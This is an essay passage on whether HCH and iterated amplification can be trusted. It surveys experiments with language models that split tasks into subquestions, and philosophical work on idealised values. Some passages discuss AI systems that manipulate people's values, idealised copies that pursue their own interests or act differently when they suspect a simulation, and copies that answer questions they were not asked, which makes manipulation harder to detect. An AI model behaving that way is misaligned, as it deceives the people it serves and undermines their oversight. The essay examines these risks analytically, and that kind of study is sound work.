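Shah also noted that if each agent asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which could use strategies that no real organisation can. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no particular reason to expect the trend to reverse at some enormous size.

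The comparison is a good reason not to take the strong hypothesis for granted, but it does not refute the hypothesis. HCH could use a thousand copies just to word one question well, which few organisations could do. This would help in the example of the lawyer and the business owner, because the lawyer could ask as many questions as necessary. It would help less in the laser example, where nobody knows in advance which two facts need to be combined.

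### Models that choose their own subquestions

Language models have made such experiments much easier, because a model can split a problem and call copies of itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave a model access to a long text but at first showed it only the text's length and opening words. The model then wrote programs to look at parts of the text, send them with questions to copies of itself or to a smaller model, and combine the replies. The programs stored the results as variables, much like the pointers in Ought's version of HCH.

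*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter design that is closer to weak HCH. When a model calls a copy of itself, the copy sees only the text of its subproblem and returns only an answer.

Splitting a question into parts can help a lot. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had to answer questions about pairs of entries in a long list. It scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 44 when it could write programs but not call another model, and 58 when it could also call a smaller model. When those calls could make further calls, the score rose to about 66 with two levels of calls and 76 with three.

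More levels did not always help. On a simpler test, which involved sorting a long list of questions into categories and counting them, Qwen3-Coder scored 43.5 without calls and 48 with one level, but only 26 with two and 32 with three. It often made programming errors, and more levels meant more places to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and long delays.

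Another test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the question about Hugh. It uses long problems built from subproblems that depend on one another, so there is certainly a good way to split them. GPT-5.2 attempted the problems alone, then with the ability to split them as it liked, and then with the researchers' hints on how to split them. The table gives the percentage it solved in each case.

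| Subject | Alone | With its own splits | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the model's own splits worked well. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse when it split the problems than when it didn't. With hints, it did better than it had alone, which suggests that it could handle many of the pieces but had trouble finding them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the first attempt at a split strongly affected the result on the test with the list of questions, although the model often recovered from a bad one.

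In several other studies, people split the questions. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports that a model with only half a billion parameters went from 5% to 91% on one task, without any training, when given smaller questions. But the method relies on labels written by a human author, and writing them was the one task that did not break into smaller ones.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a procedure close to iterated amplification. A model answers the parts of a problem, a fixed rule combines the answers, and the results become training data for a model that answers the whole problem at once. Here too, the researchers decide how to divide the problem. For example, they split a chain of computer commands into single commands, and a long number into blocks of three to seven digits.

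A computer can also search for a good split. *SCOPE* (2026) starts with a written policy as one question, tries ways of dividing it into simpler conditions, and keeps the version that scores best. It had the highest or joint-highest accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, and it divided policies into more conditions for weaker models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on a coaching task, the best version kept the policy as one question. This search needs a way to score each attempt, which Hugh would not have for a new question about policy.

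The best way to split a question also depends on who will answer the parts. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) trained one program to set subgoals for another, taking into account what the second could do. On one set of 2,000 tasks, the second program used these subgoals to solve about 110 tasks it had failed when given subgoals from a known correct solution, although the known solution's subgoals still worked better overall. HCH has an advantage here because Hugh writes his questions for copies of himself and has some idea of what they will find easy.

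Splitting a question can't supply facts that nobody in the tree has. If Hugh has no measurements of the river bed, for example, asking ten smaller questions about it won't produce them. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for language models, though it also finds that splitting helps them abstain when they lack the answer.

### From models to people

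When a model solves a task by calling copies of itself that each see a small part, the task can be split that way, and a reasoner can find the split without reading everything at once. A person might find it too. But GPT-5 starts every call with a knowledge of calculus, law and programming that hardly any person has, so its success doesn't answer cousin_it's objection, which was about people who would have to learn the subject within a day.

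Failures are just as hard to interpret. Qwen3-Coder's programming errors are weak evidence about Hugh, and newer models may avoid them. The results in mathematics and computer science are more worrying, because a person can also divide a problem badly and be unable to tell. The researchers knew the right answers in all these tests, and Zhang and colleagues allowed at most three levels of calls. High scores on such tasks also don't establish universality, which would require HCH to match everything a somewhat smaller computation could work out.

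Researchers could test the strong hypothesis more directly by giving a person a hard question with a known answer and a day to write subquestions, which experts would then answer correctly. If the person still reached the wrong conclusion, they must have split the question or combined the answers badly. Other participants could then try to answer the subquestions, to check whether they were easier than the original. The experiment would work only for questions that experts can already answer.

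## Whether deliberation about values has a result worth trusting

A load test can show whether Hugh's copies were right about a bridge. But suppose a town has enough money to build only one of a clinic, a school or a flood wall, and the council asks HCH which to choose. Engineers can estimate what each project would do, but no test shows which result is better. Someone who reads HCH as an account of enlightened judgment may therefore define the best choice by Hugh's values as whatever HCH recommends.

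Trusting HCH's conclusions about values requires the premise that what a person would conclude after ideal deliberation has authority for that person now. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, raises the question of whether something is in a person's interest because their ideal self would choose it, or whether their ideal self would choose it because it is in their interest. If the ideal self chooses it because it is good, there is a fact to get right, and an argument for trust has to show that Hugh's copies would get it right. If the choice makes it good, there is no independent fact for HCH to get wrong, and the argument has to explain why HCH's verdict counts when many other processes could also start from Hugh and reach a verdict.

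### Advice from a better-informed self

In *Facts and Values*, first published in 1986, Railton (2003) applies a premise of this kind to a person's own good, leaving morality aside. As Loeb (1995) quotes him, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to their ends.

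In another paper from 1986, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, Railton calls the actual person A and the informed one A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want in A's own circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for itself. If a labourer's informed self has studied mathematics, it may want to spend its days proving theorems, which would be a poor life for a man who knows no mathematics.

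This account explains how people can want things that are bad for them, such as a glass of petrol they mistake for gin. It also connects a person's good to something that could motivate them. Rosati (1995), who named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, adds that they seem to solve the problem of comparing very different lives. An adviser who knew what it was like to live as a monk and as a surgeon could say which life was better for you.

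Critics doubt that such an adviser is possible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". He argues that some lives can be known only by living them, but that a person who remembers many other lives cannot know what it is like to live one life and know no other. Rosati objects that an adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that no one person can combine. An adviser with those traits might be too different from the actual person to speak for them.

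HCH avoids part of this problem because every copy is Hugh, with his ordinary limits. But those limits also keep HCH from being fully informed. No copy can find out in a day what forty years in a monastery are like, and the Hugh at the top decides from short reports. So we can't treat HCH's conclusions as authoritative on the ground that they are based on everything relevant.

### Too many versions of one person

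In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. He had been inclined to accept this view, but found that nothing seems to determine which idealisation to use.

The values a person would reach with full information are an obvious candidate for a result worth trusting, but a mind that could hold that information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world consists of patterns of light moving among tiny machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about.

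Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he may regard the novel as brainwashing, even though he would say afterward that ideal deliberation includes it.

Carlsmith could use his present attitudes to choose the process, but those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken, since some people would choose a process that shuts out evidence early. Or he could require that the idealised person approve of the process that produced him. Carlsmith thinks this test is too easy to pass, because someone who brainwashed him into caring only about paperclips could also make him grateful for it. In other cases, no option passes. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a person who will prefer being single if they marry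 and prefer being married if they stay single.

One of Carlsmith's examples closely resembles HCH. Ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and they take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. He asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years. Full HCH has no limit on the number of copies, but somebody still has to decide how long each copy gets to think, whether copies share a memory, and which day of Hugh's life they all start from.

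### How the order of questions can decide the answer

The town's decision shows how such details could matter. Hugh cares about how badly off the people helped are, how long the benefit lasts, and how many people it reaches. He ranks the projects as follows:

| What Hugh cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need of the people helped | Clinic | School | Flood wall |
| How long the benefit lasts | School | Flood wall | Clinic |
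| Number of people helped | Flood wall | Clinic | School |

When he compares two projects, he prefers the one that does better on two of the three counts. He therefore prefers the clinic to the school, the school to the flood wall, and the flood wall to the clinic. If he asks one copy to compare two projects and another to compare the winner with the remaining project, the result depends on which two projects the first copy compares.

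| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic and school | Clinic | Clinic and flood wall | Flood wall |
| School and flood wall | School | School and clinic | Clinic |
| Flood wall and clinic | Flood wall | Flood wall and school | School |

Every copy has the same facts and applies Hugh's own rule correctly. The project left out of the first comparison always wins.

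Hugh's recommendation also depends on how much time he has. With five minutes, he might consider only need and recommend the clinic. With an hour, he might compare the clinic with the school, then the winner with the flood wall, and recommend the flood wall. With a day, he would make all three comparisons and find that each project loses to another.

A bookmaker could exploit this conflict, since Hugh would pay a little to exchange the school for the clinic, the clinic for the flood wall, and the flood wall for the school. He can end the conflict by reversing any one of the three preferences, but each reversal puts a different project first. The clinic comes first if he decides it is better than the flood wall, the school if he decides it is better than the clinic, and the flood wall if he decides it is better than the school. He might instead give each count a weight, but choosing the weights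 is another question about values. For a factual question, outside feedback could at least show which repair was a mistake.

The example shows that the result of careful deliberation can depend on procedure, but not that it usually does. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical question and guesses that people's conclusions would be fairly sensitive to where they started. Researchers could test a small part of this by giving similar groups the same question about values and varying the order of the subquestions or the time limit.

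### Values outside familiar conditions

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, worries that human values may break down in unfamiliar situations, much as machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He suspects that people behave sensibly in only a small region of possible situations, and that its boundaries are hard to identify.

An AI that wanted to help could push people out of this region. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, invent entertainments they could not resist, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. It could in effect be searching for situations in which people's values fail, even while trying to find out what they most want. A large HCH might do the same to the Hugh at the top if a billion copies search for the considerations that will move him most.

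A copy of Hugh that exists for one day may also wonder whether it is in a simulation and act differently as a result. Dai points out that a selfish idealised person may pursue its own interests over those of the person it is supposed to represent.

Dai also worries that AIs serving someone else could deliberately manipulate people. A manipulator can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the intended values, while a defender has the harder task of telling manipulation from useful information. People who are still working out their values can't protect themselves by blocking all outside messages, as people sure of simple values can, because they need to hear from others.

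One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong when those values are the standard. Dai replied that a person's reactions may be close to random outside familiar conditions, and that it does not seem right to treat random reactions as their real values. This is plausible, but anyone who uses HCH as the standard then has to say which of Hugh's reactions count before HCH can produce an answer. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, another reply, points out that the same change may be an improvement under one ethical system and corruption under another.

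Another reader was more optimistic, because people can use explicit reasoning to notice that a situation is strange, and such reasoning has worked in conditions far from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe, and it isn't clear what to do when the two conflict.

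cousin_it, who had also raised the possibility of a universal answer, trusted instinct more than reflection. A grand theory may call for killing a class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong is then a safeguard. HCH could weaken this safeguard. A copy that works out one lemma of the theory, or the cost of one item in the plan, may see nothing that would provoke the feeling.

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is hard. He disagreed mildly with Dai about how urgent the problem is compared with making AI systems try to help at all. He also suggested that an AI could be corrigible to an idealised person in a safe environment, instead of to people as they are now. This might protect people from some of the pressures Dai describes, but someone would still have to decide how to idealise the person.

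### When a copy answers a different question

Even if Hugh's values are excellent, his copies may not answer the questions they receive. Joe Collman made this argument about debate in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. In his example, a judge must choose the better answer to "What is 2 + 2?" One debater answers "4". The other describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues convincingly that choosing this answer would do the most good. A judge who cares mainly about consequences may choose it.

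A reader objected that the judge could choose "4" and still use the other debater's plan. Collman replied that the choice also trains the debaters. He compared the judge to someone in a burning building who has asked when to have lunch. That person would want to reward whoever mentioned the fire, so as to hear about other dangers in future.

Shimi extended the argument to HCH. Copies don't need to train one another, but a copy can affect the world only through its reply. A copy asked to estimate the cost of the flood wall might use its reply to warn of an epidemic instead. Ought describes the job as returning whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked, which arguably permits this.

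The problem may be smaller in HCH than in debate. The copy that asked about the flood wall has the same values and background knowledge as the copy that answered, so it could usually have thought of the epidemic itself. A long enough reply could also contain both the warning and the estimate. But a large branch of the tree may discover something that no copy above it knows. Collman expects the problem to become serious soon after a system is better than its users at deciding what they should ask next.

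If well-meaning copies sometimes ignore the question, an irrelevant reply is no longer good evidence that something has gone wrong, so manipulation is harder to detect. Allowing only "yes" or "no" answers would prevent most irrelevant replies, but would also make HCH much less useful. Collman considered choosing a person who always follows the rules, but he doubted that anyone would do so regardless of the arguments they heard, and he did not want a system that reasoned from the values of someone who would.

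### Which assumption would be enough

Convergence, the assumption that every reasonable way of idealising Hugh leads to the same verdict, might support trust. The order of questions and the length of a copy's day would then not matter. But someone has to decide which procedures are reasonable. The verdicts will differ if brainwashing is included, while agreement among procedures very similar to HCH proves little.

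The procedures might also agree because they all go wrong in the same way. Carlsmith imagines a harmful idea that takes hold of every version of a person on the way to full information. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. Convergence would therefore show that there is one answer, but not that Hugh has to accept it.

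Endorsement in advance comes closer to explaining why the answer has authority. If Hugh understands how HCH works and agrees to accept its verdict, the verdict binds him roughly as an arbitrator's decision would. This leaves open whether he was wise to agree. He might learn that HCH would have him give up something he cherishes, and take that as a reason to withdraw. His agreement also doesn't bind the other people in the town.

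In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, someone who appears to be Christiano suggests making the endorsement gradual, so that a person approves each small improvement in their situation, such as removing the threat of war, before it is made. The writer grants that what an idealised self would judge good is a useful guide to goodness but does not work as a definition of it. Carlsmith agreed that the gradual process was a reasonable one to defer to. But approval of each step does not guarantee approval of the whole. If Hugh starts with 100 commitments and approves replacing one of them at each step, he may have none of the original commitments left after 100 steps.

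A weaker claim is that HCH's verdict will be acceptable, which would mean that the probability of HCH recommending something from a list of unacceptable outcomes is at most ε. The clinic, the school and the flood wall might all be acceptable. Carlsmith notes that a person's idealised selves could disagree about a great deal and still all reject a life devoted to eating bricks. He also accepts that it can be reasonable to defer to a process that is merely better than one's present judgment. The weaker claim would be enough to justify using HCH as an adviser, but not to make it the standard of what is good.

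A stronger form of the claim, that Hugh should always let HCH decide, runs into the original premise again. Suppose he now scores the clinic at 10 and the flood wall at 5, while HCH scores them at 4 and 10. By his present scores, following HCH costs him 5 points. If p is the probability he gives to HCH's scores being the right ones, and he treats his own as right otherwise, he should follow HCH only if

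5(1 − p) + 10p > 10(1 − p) + 4p,

which means that p must be above 5/11, or about 45%. Total Trust can't supply this probability, because it compares expectations about a quantity that Hugh and HCH both accept, and here they disagree about what to measure.

The most useful assumption for an argument about HCH is therefore that deliberation avoids unacceptable outcomes. This doesn't require a single ideal Hugh or a promise to obey one, and researchers could test part of it by varying the order of questions and the time allowed. They would still need to list the unacceptable outcomes without relying on HCH, and nobody has shown that the list would be complete or that ε would stay small in the unfamiliar conditions that worry Dai.
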